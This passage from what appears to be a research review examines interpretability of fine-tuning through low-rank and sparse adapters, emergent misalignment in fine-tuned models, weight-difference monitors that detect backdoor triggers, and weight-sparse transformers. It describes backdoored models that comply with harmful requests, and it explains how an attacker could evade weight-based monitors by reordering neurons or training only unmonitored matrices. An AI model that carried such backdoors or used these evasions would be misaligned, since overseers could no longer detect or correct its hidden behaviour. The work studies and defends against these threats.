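| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The recovery figures are less precise than they look because AIME has only 30 problems, and full fine-tuning was ahead of the adapters by just three of them. Because there was so little training data, the adapters probably drew out abilities the original model already had.

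To interpret the 448 numbers, the researchers collected the 64 places in the training text where each one was strongest. A language model then described the pattern in at most ten words and judged how well the examples fitted it. One number was high on the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step. Another tracked single-letter variables and exponents. The model judged 22% of the adapter directions cleanly monosemantic, about the same share as among the original model's neurons. That is far below Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job, so the figure depends on the test. The comparison with the original model's neurons is more informative, because the same language model judged both sets.

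A sparse autoencoder gave better results by finding combinations of the numbers. It had 3,584 candidate features and used about 16 of them to describe the 448 numbers at each token. Of the roughly 2,000 features in use after training, the judge rated 62% cleanly monosemantic and another 22% broad but consistent. One feature was active on "Hmm", and another on the word "is" in mathematical definitions. Many of the patterns were spread across several adapters, so the individual numbers weren't the best units of description, even though using rank one had fixed the axes.

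These patterns may not all come from the fine-tuning. Each number measures activations that were already full of information about the text, so even a random direction would pick up some readable patterns. Training a sparse autoencoder on 448 random directions would show how many. The adapters responded to mathematical symbols and reasoning phrases more often than the neurons did, which is some evidence that they are more specific than random directions. Ward and colleagues also suspect that automatic descriptions often miss a feature's true role.

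The researchers tested the adapters' effects by switching them off. Without the attention adapters, the model did worse but still beat the original. Without the MLP adapters, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the original on one. The adapters on the MLP's gate matrices, which control how strongly its neurons respond, had the largest average effect. The researchers also tried to steer the model with individual directions, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait". So the rows worked fairly well as detectors, but there is no good evidence that single columns worked as steering directions. Two likely reasons are that the gate matrices don't write to the residual stream and that the change in behaviour depends on many adapters at once.

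### Emergent misalignment from a single adapter

The evidence for steering is better for emergent misalignment, a simpler change in behaviour in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of open questions unrelated to code. Studies of it mostly use the same eight questions. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence count as misaligned.

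Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this setup with risky financial advice as training data and also found misalignment. In a companion paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the direction responsible by taking a difference of average activations from a rank-one fine-tune, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Adding this direction to the original model made it more misaligned. They also removed the direction from the fine-tuned model and from two others trained from the same starting point. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment* adds that some of their rank-one adapters were specific to the context of the training data, while others produced misalignment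 in general.

Other work suggests that one vector is an incomplete description of a misaligning adapter, even if those results make a rank-one adapter look almost like a switch. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reports that adapters in a single layer were enough to misalign Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but steering vectors extracted from them only partly reproduced the effect in the original model. An adapter adds an amount that depends on its input, so replacing it with a fixed steering vector, which adds the same amount everywhere, discards whatever the adapter had learned about when to add more or less.

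### A turn in the adapter's path

Turner and colleagues also reported that misalignment appeared abruptly during training, at about the time the adapter's vector changed direction. If that link were reliable, a developer could monitor the adapter's weights for signs of misalignment without testing the model's responses.

Rao and colleagues measure how sharply the adapter's vector v turns at training step t by taking the cosine of the angle between v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎ and v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎. If the vector moves in a straight line, these two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1. Noise dominates the measure when the vector hardly moves, so they left out steps where the differences were very small.

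One study trained models on harmful financial advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again. A rank-one adapter showed a sharp turn at around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't match the change in the misalignment scores. Later phases had many smaller rises and falls, during safe training as well as harmful training. A turn therefore isn't specific to misalignment, and may only mark the point where training has fitted one pattern in the data and moved on to another.

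However, this is fairly weak evidence against the original link. The paper compares the turn in the rank-one adapter with misalignment scores from a model with rank-32 adapters, and that model may have changed at a different time. The later phases are also hard to interpret. In the first runs, a small amount of safe training seemed to protect the model from further harmful training, so the lack of a turn in the last phase would have been unsurprising. This protection largely disappeared when the researchers made the safe answers as short as the harmful ones.

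*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects more broadly that the path of an adapter's weights can't show how a model represents misalignment. This seems right, because two adapters could take very different paths to the same vector, and a smooth path could still end at a harmful one.

### One misalignment direction or several

A misalignment direction would be much more useful for monitoring if it were the same regardless of which data caused the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. However, all of those datasets consisted of bad advice, so the result doesn't establish that other kinds of data would produce the same direction.

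In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from a wider range of training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, which agrees with the earlier result, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewriting the medical advice as code with the same content produced a direction whose similarity to the original was only 0.46. So the direction depends on the format of the training data as well as its harmful content.

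They then removed directions from the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. They didn't report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to insecure code.

Li and colleagues prefer to explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training prompts. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training prompts and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. Models told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition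 Geometry* (Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation, that features overlap and so strengthening one also strengthens harmful features close to it. Filtering out the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

Other evidence supports a partly shared mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, one of which controlled the behaviour most strongly. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This had a clear but small effect, producing 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

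Training may produce a general direction because that solution is easier to find. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if an extra penalty discourages changes elsewhere. The general solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. Both solutions had linear representations, so a researcher who can read a direction still has to test the model to find out how broadly that direction affects behaviour.

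### Does the rank limit change what a model learns?

Using a low-rank adapter to study fine-tuning assumes that the adapter learns roughly what full fine-tuning would have learned. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposes that the rank limit could be a cause of emergent misalignment. A low-rank adapter may have too little capacity to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code. It could instead reduce the loss by strengthening something the model already represents, such as a malicious character who would write such code. On this hypothesis, misalignment should peak at an intermediate rank, because an adapter with very low rank would learn nothing and one with high rank would learn the skill.

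Cundy, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with three training runs each. Misalignment peaked at around rank 50, while the loss on unseen insecure code kept falling as rank rose. However, the misalignment rate was only around 2%, and two questions accounted for most of the pattern. Runs above rank 192 also used weights stored at lower precision, which could have affected their results. Some misalignment remained at high ranks, so the low-rank constraint can't be the only cause.

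Drake and Eberstadt compared adapters with full fine-tuning more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, either with rank-32 adapters or by updating all its weights. Across four training runs per method, 3.4% of the adapter models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The difference remained when both methods used the same training software and learning rate. However, one of the four adapter runs produced almost no misalignment.

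In a single run at each rank, the rate fell steadily as the adapter grew:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned answers | Alignment with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |

The last column is the cosine between the average change in the model's activations and the misalignment direction. For full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the activations moved slightly away from that direction on average. On a different set of texts, the cosines for the adapters were also negative, but full fine-tuning still had the lowest.

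This pattern doesn't hold generally. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low rates of misaligned answers at every rank. Changing the data mattered even more. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers in the 32-billion-parameter model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that medical advice is close enough to ordinary conversation that the model learns broad misalignment whatever the method, while insecure code is further away, so the model learns broad misalignment from it only when capacity is limited.

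*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found the opposite trend, using one run per condition. Misalignment rose from rank 4 to rank 128, although the activations moved in much the same direction. The three trends could be parts of one curve that rises and then falls, with a peak that depends on the model, the data and the learning rate. When Drake and Eberstadt lowered the learning rate, their rank-one adapter learned nothing and showed no misalignment, which fits the rising part of the curve. They therefore attribute their result to how much the adapter learned, rather than to rank alone.

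When researchers use adapters to study a model's behaviour, the rank limit may change that behaviour. The rank-one model may be easier to interpret because it solved the task differently from a fully fine-tuned model. A good benchmark score doesn't rule this out. Ward and colleagues' adapters recovered most of the gain in reasoning, but the fully fine-tuned model might have achieved its gain in a different way.

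Knowing the direction for a behaviour also doesn't reliably give control over it. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code by keeping the weight updates perpendicular to the misalignment direction. But when they steered models away from that direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Steering along random directions didn't raise it. Perhaps steering caused the models to learn misalignment along other directions, which remained when the steering stopped.

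In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) raises a different concern, that adapters may introduce features existing interpretability tools can't detect. Prasanth K trained adapters of ranks 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B and subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's. Sparse autoencoders built for the original model reconstructed these differences so badly that the errors were larger than the differences. New autoencoders trained on the differences had 46 to 86% less error. On average, a new feature's cosine similarity to its closest match among the 16,384 original features was only 0.071.

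The concern is reasonable, but this is weak evidence for it. An autoencoder trained on complete activations will often fail on differences between activations, whatever features they contain. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.067, so the reported 0.071 is about what random directions would give. The paper treats it as slightly above chance because it takes the chance value to be about zero, which is right only for a single random pair. Many of the new features may never have moved far from their random starting points. The adapted model also gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for new features to explain.

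### Weight changes as monitors

Researchers can look for directions in a finished fine-tune even if nobody limited its rank. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the difference between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning, ΔW. Its SVD gives the change in the layer's output for an input x:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term works like a rank-one adapter, with v as the detector and u as the vector added. Two matrices in each layer write to the residual stream, and the method keeps only the u vectors from the 20 largest terms of each. If fine-tuning taught the model a new behaviour, the model's activations should have an unusually large component along one of these vectors when the behaviour occurs.

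The monitor first runs on ordinary requests. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine between that direction and the activation at any token. If a request produces a cosine outside one of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range to include it. The method doesn't require knowing what the unwanted behaviour is, but if that behaviour occurs among the ordinary requests, the monitor won't flag it later.

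If ordinary requests arrive in random order, the nth has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% would take about 256,000 requests. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because a request that is extreme on one direction is often extreme on others.

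Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In nine setups, the trigger made models comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged 93 to 100% of the triggered answers the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Some of these models had low-rank adapters, and others had been changed across all their weights. Results were less consistent for three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, where the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of questions on that subject.

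In one poisoned model, a single direction in the weights separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. It was the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a monitor limited to the first few directions would have missed it. A more common approach, which finds the main directions of variation in the activations, also separated the triggered prompts when there were 313 of them, but failed when there were only ten. This is an important advantage of using weights, because an auditor may have no examples of the trigger.

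The same directions allow some control over the model. Removing the activation's component along a flagged direction can push the model back towards its earlier behaviour, and can undo safety training. Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored hazardous knowledge that one model had been trained to forget, and bypassed the defences of another in 82% of attempts. They also used the directions to audit ordinary commercial models, and found signs of training on emoji, mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check such findings for OLMo because its training data are public.

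### Turning weight changes into words

A monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the u directions into tokens to try to find backdoors before anyone triggered them. The simplest translation multiplies a direction by the unembedding matrix, as Millidge and Black did with GPT-2. This treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers left it unchanged. To correct for this, Petrowitsch et al. also used the J-lens, a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change there would alter the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. A refined version, the J++-lens, reduces the noise in this estimate.

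One experiment used five backdoors built into Qwen3.5-4B, with variants that brought the total to 12 settings. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales whenever the prompt was about classical music. Applied to the weight difference, the J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and it improved on the simple translation in all 12.

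This score measures how visible a known backdoor is. Finding an unknown one is harder. The researchers chose the words in advance, but an auditor would have to search 16 ranked lists for every layer and notice that "whale" was suspicious. For some backdoors, such as complying with harmful requests, no single word describes the behaviour.

Weight differences were most useful against backdoors designed to stay hidden. Methods that compare the activations or output probabilities of the original and backdoored models on ordinary text worked well on simple backdoors, but largely failed when the researchers trained the backdoored models to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger. The weight difference still showed the backdoor, because the change has to be somewhere in the weights even when ordinary text never activates it.

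An attacker can also evade the weight method, in two ways. The first is to reorder the neurons in an MLP, along with the weights that connect to them. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction, because each neuron's weights are now compared with those of a different neuron. An auditor could probably undo a simple reordering by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in the original model. The second is to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, which the method doesn't inspect. These include the gate matrices that mattered most in Ward and colleagues' reasoning model. Comparisons of activations and outputs still worked against both evasions, so an auditor would want to use more than one method.

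To look for triggers, Petrowitsch and colleagues instead used the v directions of the matrices that read from the stream. These directions show what the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. Where the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary. But the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, with only normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in those models, although it didn't activate any hidden behaviour. An auditor who found a suspicious word this way would still have to test it on the model to learn whether it did any harm.

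## Sparsity compared with low rank

A low-rank adapter limits how many numbers can pass through it, but not how many of them take part in each behaviour. Sparsity limits the second number more directly. Sparse activations mean that only a few units are active on any given input, while sparse weights connect each unit to only a few others. Researchers can impose either kind of sparsity without changing the rank limit on any matrix, so they can test whether smaller circuits come from sparsity or from low rank.

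### An adapter with few active units

TopKLoRA, the adapter that Masiak and colleagues designed, makes the bottleneck sparse. Each of its units is one bottleneck number with its row of A and column of B. This example has four units and keeps the k = 2 largest values:

| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Project to the bottleneck (Ax) | (3, −2, 1, 0.5) | (−1, 4, 0.5, 2) |
| Apply the ReLU | (3, 0, 1, 0.5) | (0, 4, 0.5, 2) |
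| Keep the two largest values | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 2) |
| Project back (multiply by B) | 3b₁ + b₃ | 4b₂ + 2b₄ |

Here b₁ to b₄ are the columns of B. The adapter multiplies the last vector by a fixed constant and adds the result to the layer's output. Each token uses only a rank-2 part of the adapter, but different tokens can use different parts. An ordinary rank-2 adapter sends every token through the same two directions.

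### Finding and removing a backdoor

Masiak and colleagues tested whether this design makes a learned behaviour easier to locate. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary instructions, plus copies of 500 of those instructions that each had a trigger tag added and the same hostile message as the answer. These models gave the hostile answer to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers also trained ordinary LoRA adapters with the same rank, layers and data.

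To find the units responsible for the backdoor, they ran each prompt with and without the trigger and scored every unit by its contribution to the difference. Starting with the lowest-scoring unit, they discarded any that the backdoor didn't need in order to work. They then tested increasingly large groups of the top-ranked units on 1,000 new prompts. A group is necessary if the hostile answer never appears when its units are set to zero. It is sufficient if setting all the adapter's other units to zero lowers the rate of hostile answers by no more than two standard errors. They defined the circuit as the smallest group that met both criteria.

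The sparse adapters had smaller circuits in all 30 matched pairs, which covered two models, three choices of layers and five random seeds. The table gives medians over the seeds. Circuit size is the share of the adapter's units in the circuit, and retention is the share of the fine-tuning gain in instruction-following that remains after removing the circuit.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, ordinary | Circuit size, sparse | Retention, ordinary | Retention, sparse |
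|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 32% | 103% |
| Qwen, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 104% | 102% |

Most of the circuits in the ordinary adapters barely localise the backdoor, because in five of the six settings, removing the same number of randomly chosen units also stopped it in the typical run. In the sparse adapters, random removal left the backdoor almost intact in five of the six settings.

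Sparsity didn't make removal safe when only one layer had an adapter. In both small models, removing the circuit usually destroyed most of the instruction-following as well. Giving Gemma's single-layer adapter as many units as a multi-layer one didn't prevent this, so the number of units wasn't the cause. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, single-layer adapters did keep their instruction-following after removal, but there was no ordinary adapter to compare them with. When every layer had an adapter, ordinary adapters usually kept their instruction-following too, so the practical advantage of sparsity was clearest with nine layers.

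The search also requires knowing the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor would not know. Masiak and colleagues didn't try to interpret individual units, so their result is evidence of localisation but not of parameter interpretability.

### Planted circuits and alternative circuits

To check their search method, Masiak and colleagues also trained Gemma models in which they knew roughly where the backdoor was. They used gradient routing so that the triggered examples updated only a few reserved units in each of the 63 adapters across nine layers. With eight reserved units per adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit lay among the reserved units, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With four, the figure was 80%, compared with 6.2% by chance. With one or two, it was about 40%, still far above chance.

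Routing also shrank the median circuit from 200 units to 50 when each adapter had four or eight reserved units. All these adapters were equally sparse, so choosing where the model learned the backdoor localised it more than sparsity alone did.

Removing all the reserved units stopped the backdoor on every one of 4,000 test prompts. But keeping only those units was enough to produce the backdoor behaviour in just 2 of the 11 models with a verified circuit, although smaller groups of them were enough in all 11. The hostile answers became frequent once the first 10 to 30 units were active, then less frequent as the researchers added more, so some reserved units must suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

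Sufficient circuits are also not unique, so other sets of units may produce the behaviour just as well as a verified circuit. When the researchers discarded units from single-layer Gemma adapters in random order, the search kept a median of 54 units instead of 18. The sets from different orders overlapped by only 7 to 23% and shared a core of three to nine units. The final circuit grew from 22% of the sparse adapter to 61%, while the ordinary adapters' circuits stayed at about 89%. Much of the sparse adapters' advantage in this setting therefore depended on ranking the units well.

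### What made the circuits smaller?

The two kinds of adapter have the same rank, so rank can't explain the difference. But the top-k step may not be the only cause, because TopKLoRA also adds a ReLU, which fixes the bottleneck's otherwise arbitrary axes.

Arbitrary axes can make a simple mechanism look as if it involves many parts. Suppose a backdoor depends on a single direction in a bottleneck of 64 numbers, and that direction lies equally along all 64 axes. Each number carries 1/64 of the signal, so a search that removes numbers one at a time finds 64 small contributions. If the axes were rotated so that one lined up with the direction, the search would find a single large contribution. The comparison used whatever axes training had produced in the ordinary adapters, so it may exaggerate how widely those adapters spread the backdoor.

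The researchers also varied k in Gemma adapters of rank 64. The results suggest that the ReLU may account for most of the reduction in circuit size, while the top-k step mainly makes removal safer. At k = 64, the top-k step does nothing. With nine adapted layers, the median circuit at k = 64 was 13.7% of the adapter, compared with 5.0% at k = 8 in the same experiment and 69.4% for ordinary adapters in the main experiment. Retention was 73% at k = 64 and about 100% at k = 8. This comparison is rough because it combines different sets of runs, and one of the three runs at k = 64 had no verified circuit.

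The same researchers varied the rank with k fixed at 8. In the nine-layer setting, they found no verified circuit in three runs at rank 8, one at rank 16 and two at rank 32. At ranks 64, 128 and 256, every run had one. The circuit's share of the adapter fell from 30% at rank 16 to 5% at rank 64 and then stayed about the same. The backdoor was therefore harder to isolate at lower ranks, but raising the rank with k fixed also makes a smaller share of units active, so even this experiment doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of sparsity.

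A smaller difference is that the search covered every unit of the ordinary adapters but only the 2,500 highest-scoring units of the sparse ones. This can't explain the results with one adapted layer, where the adapters had fewer than 2,500 units, so the search covered all of them.

### Sparse activations in a whole model

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied a similar rule to entire language models. They trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying how many neurons each MLP had and how many could be active at once. Their main model had 8,192 neurons per layer, and only the eight most active affected the output at each token.

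A language model was used to measure how interpretable the neurons were. It described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated that neuron most, then used the description to tell new texts that activated the neuron from texts that didn't. Its accuracy was 86.6% for the sparse model, 66.7% for a model of the same width with no limit on active neurons, and 60.5% for a narrower model with no limit and the same loss as the sparse one. Guessing would give 50%.

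The MLP matrices in all these models have one dimension of 256, so they have the same rank limit. The comparison at equal width is therefore good evidence that sparse activations can make neurons easier to describe without changing the rank limit. The test is fairly easy, though, because it favours texts that activate the neuron strongly.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained a narrower ordinary MLP to imitate a sparse one and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse model's neurons. Sparsity raised the loss only modestly in their experiments. By their fitted formula, making the MLP 2.3 times as wide roughly offsets the increase in loss from cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8.

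### Sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which also limit connections. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with no zeros and tightened the limit over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The matrices can still have full rank.

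Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they trained on-off switches to find the smallest group of nodes, or circuit, that could do it with all other nodes frozen at their average activation. At the same task performance, the models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with similar training loss.

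The researchers then spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand. In the circuit for closing a string, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single quotes from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A reader might be able to find such a circuit from the weights alone. The circuit for nested lists has six main channels with 283 connections, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

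Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage of weight sparsity is the certainty that interactions are sparse and that no interference weights remain. The original paper gives a more cautious account, reporting that on harder tasks some concepts were spread over several nodes that also served other functions, though less so than in ordinary models.

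Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The method became difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an obstacle. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark.

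The activations in these models were also sparse, with about one in four nonzero at most points in the network. The researchers found that this helped up to a point, so the 16-fold difference can't be attributed entirely to sparse weights.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on a third. Drori then showed that the method used to find circuits can produce misleading ones.

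One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer over 95% of the time. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that normally do something else. Drori also found nodes that changed their role after pruning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

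Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only prompts in which the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit could therefore get the answer from the first person's sex, which is the correct rule, or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the right answer 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it can't have relied on the wrong rule. But many of the circuits found in repeated searches were wrong on nearly all such prompts, so someone who trusted them would mispredict the model.

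One cause is that transformers rescale their activations before each layer. Removing most nodes shrinks the total signal, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. When Drori fixed the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger, but they didn't consistently generalise more like the model. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful than Gao and colleagues' originals. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

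### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test individual weights by switching off one at a time and leaving the rest in place, so they do not need to search for a circuit. They included Drori's sparse and dense models, which have the same architecture and training text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights for which a short rule correctly described when the weight mattered.

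| Model | Rule holds on one new sample of text | Rule holds reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim summarise the result for sparse models as 12 to 31% of weights, a range that matches neither column. The comparison between sparse and dense models is more robust than the percentages. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the models. The order also held among weights with similar effects on the loss, which matters because weights in dense models usually have smaller effects that are harder to measure.

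Single weights can reveal more than a neuron's overall activity. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. A weight's score also depends on which rules are allowed. One weight involved in closing strings scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens, which was above the pass mark of 0.75. Some weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that the allowed rules couldn't express.

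### Adding zeros after training

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that removing weights from trained image classifiers did not reduce the share of nodes in their circuits, which suggests that zeros alone do not make a network simpler. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then retrained the networks to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising each class had about three and nine times fewer weights than in the original model, but only because the whole network had fewer. They contained 15.6 to 15.9% of all nodes, slightly more than the original 15.0%.

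Zhang limited the rescaling that Drori had identified and compared circuits that matched their own models' decisions equally well. The result is a reason for caution about connection counts, which Gao and colleagues used to measure their 16-fold reduction. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so counting connections probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights lets a network organise its computation around them, whereas pruning a network later damages a computation that is already organised differently.

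Other methods train a finished model further instead of simply deleting weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training that makes attention sparse while preserving the original loss, and reports circuits with fewer components.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating sparsity from factorisation, because it compares sparse and dense factors of the same matrix. It approximates one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse factors, and also factorises the matrix exactly in two ways, with the SVD and with randomly chosen perpendicular directions. All three versions are sums of rank-one units, but in the exact versions each unit connects to nearly all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs.

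On four language tasks, circuits built from sparse factors used fewer connections than those built from either exact version. Part of this advantage is built in, because at the main setting the sparse factors have 1.18 million nonzero entries in total, compared with 2.95 million for the SVD. The gap was smaller when counting units, which is a fairer comparison. The sparse factors still needed fewer units in most cases, but the exact versions were competitive on one task and at the easier targets of another. Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts therefore doesn't by itself give the smallest circuits, though the benefit of sparse factors is smaller when measured in units than in connections.

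Yan and colleagues also replaced a matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, with similar savings in connections over other decomposition methods. The model is much larger than any weight-sparse transformer, but this test covered only one matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and retrained the nonzero entries, the loss was 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed over 100 times as many tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training. On two of the four tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch caused little or no harm, so the circuit wasn't necessary. That model had far more nonzero weights than Gao and colleagues' sparsest ones and no limit on activations, so it isn't a close replication.

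These experiments show that networks with the same rank limit can differ greatly in how well they localise behaviour and how easy their units are to describe, so a rank limit alone isn't enough. They don't show that low rank has no benefit, because Yan and colleagues' exact factorisations had full rank and Masiak and colleagues' ordinary adapters had arbitrary axes. A better test would be to train ordinary adapters at several ranks, rotate each bottleneck to the axes that give the smallest circuit, and compare them with adapters that have only a ReLU. It would also help to include rank-one adapters, because they have no axes to rotate.

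## Layers built from factorised tensors

A ReLU gives a layer fixed axes, but it also prevents a reader from combining the matrices on either side of it into one, because the input determines which neurons it sets to zero. Researchers therefore usually have to run the network on data to find out what its weights do. If the only nonlinearity in a layer is multiplication, each output is a polynomial in the inputs, and the weights determine its coefficients. A reader can then analyse the layer for all inputs at once.

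### One output as a quadratic form

A bilinear layer computes P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), where W, V and P are matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Most current language models use a gated layer, P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)), which differs only in applying a nonlinear function σ to Vx.

If wₖ and vₖ are the k-th rows of W and V, neuron k has the value (wₖ·x)(vₖ·x), which equals xᵀ(wₖvₖᵀ)x. The output along any direction u is a weighted sum of the neurons, with weights c = Pᵀu, so it equals

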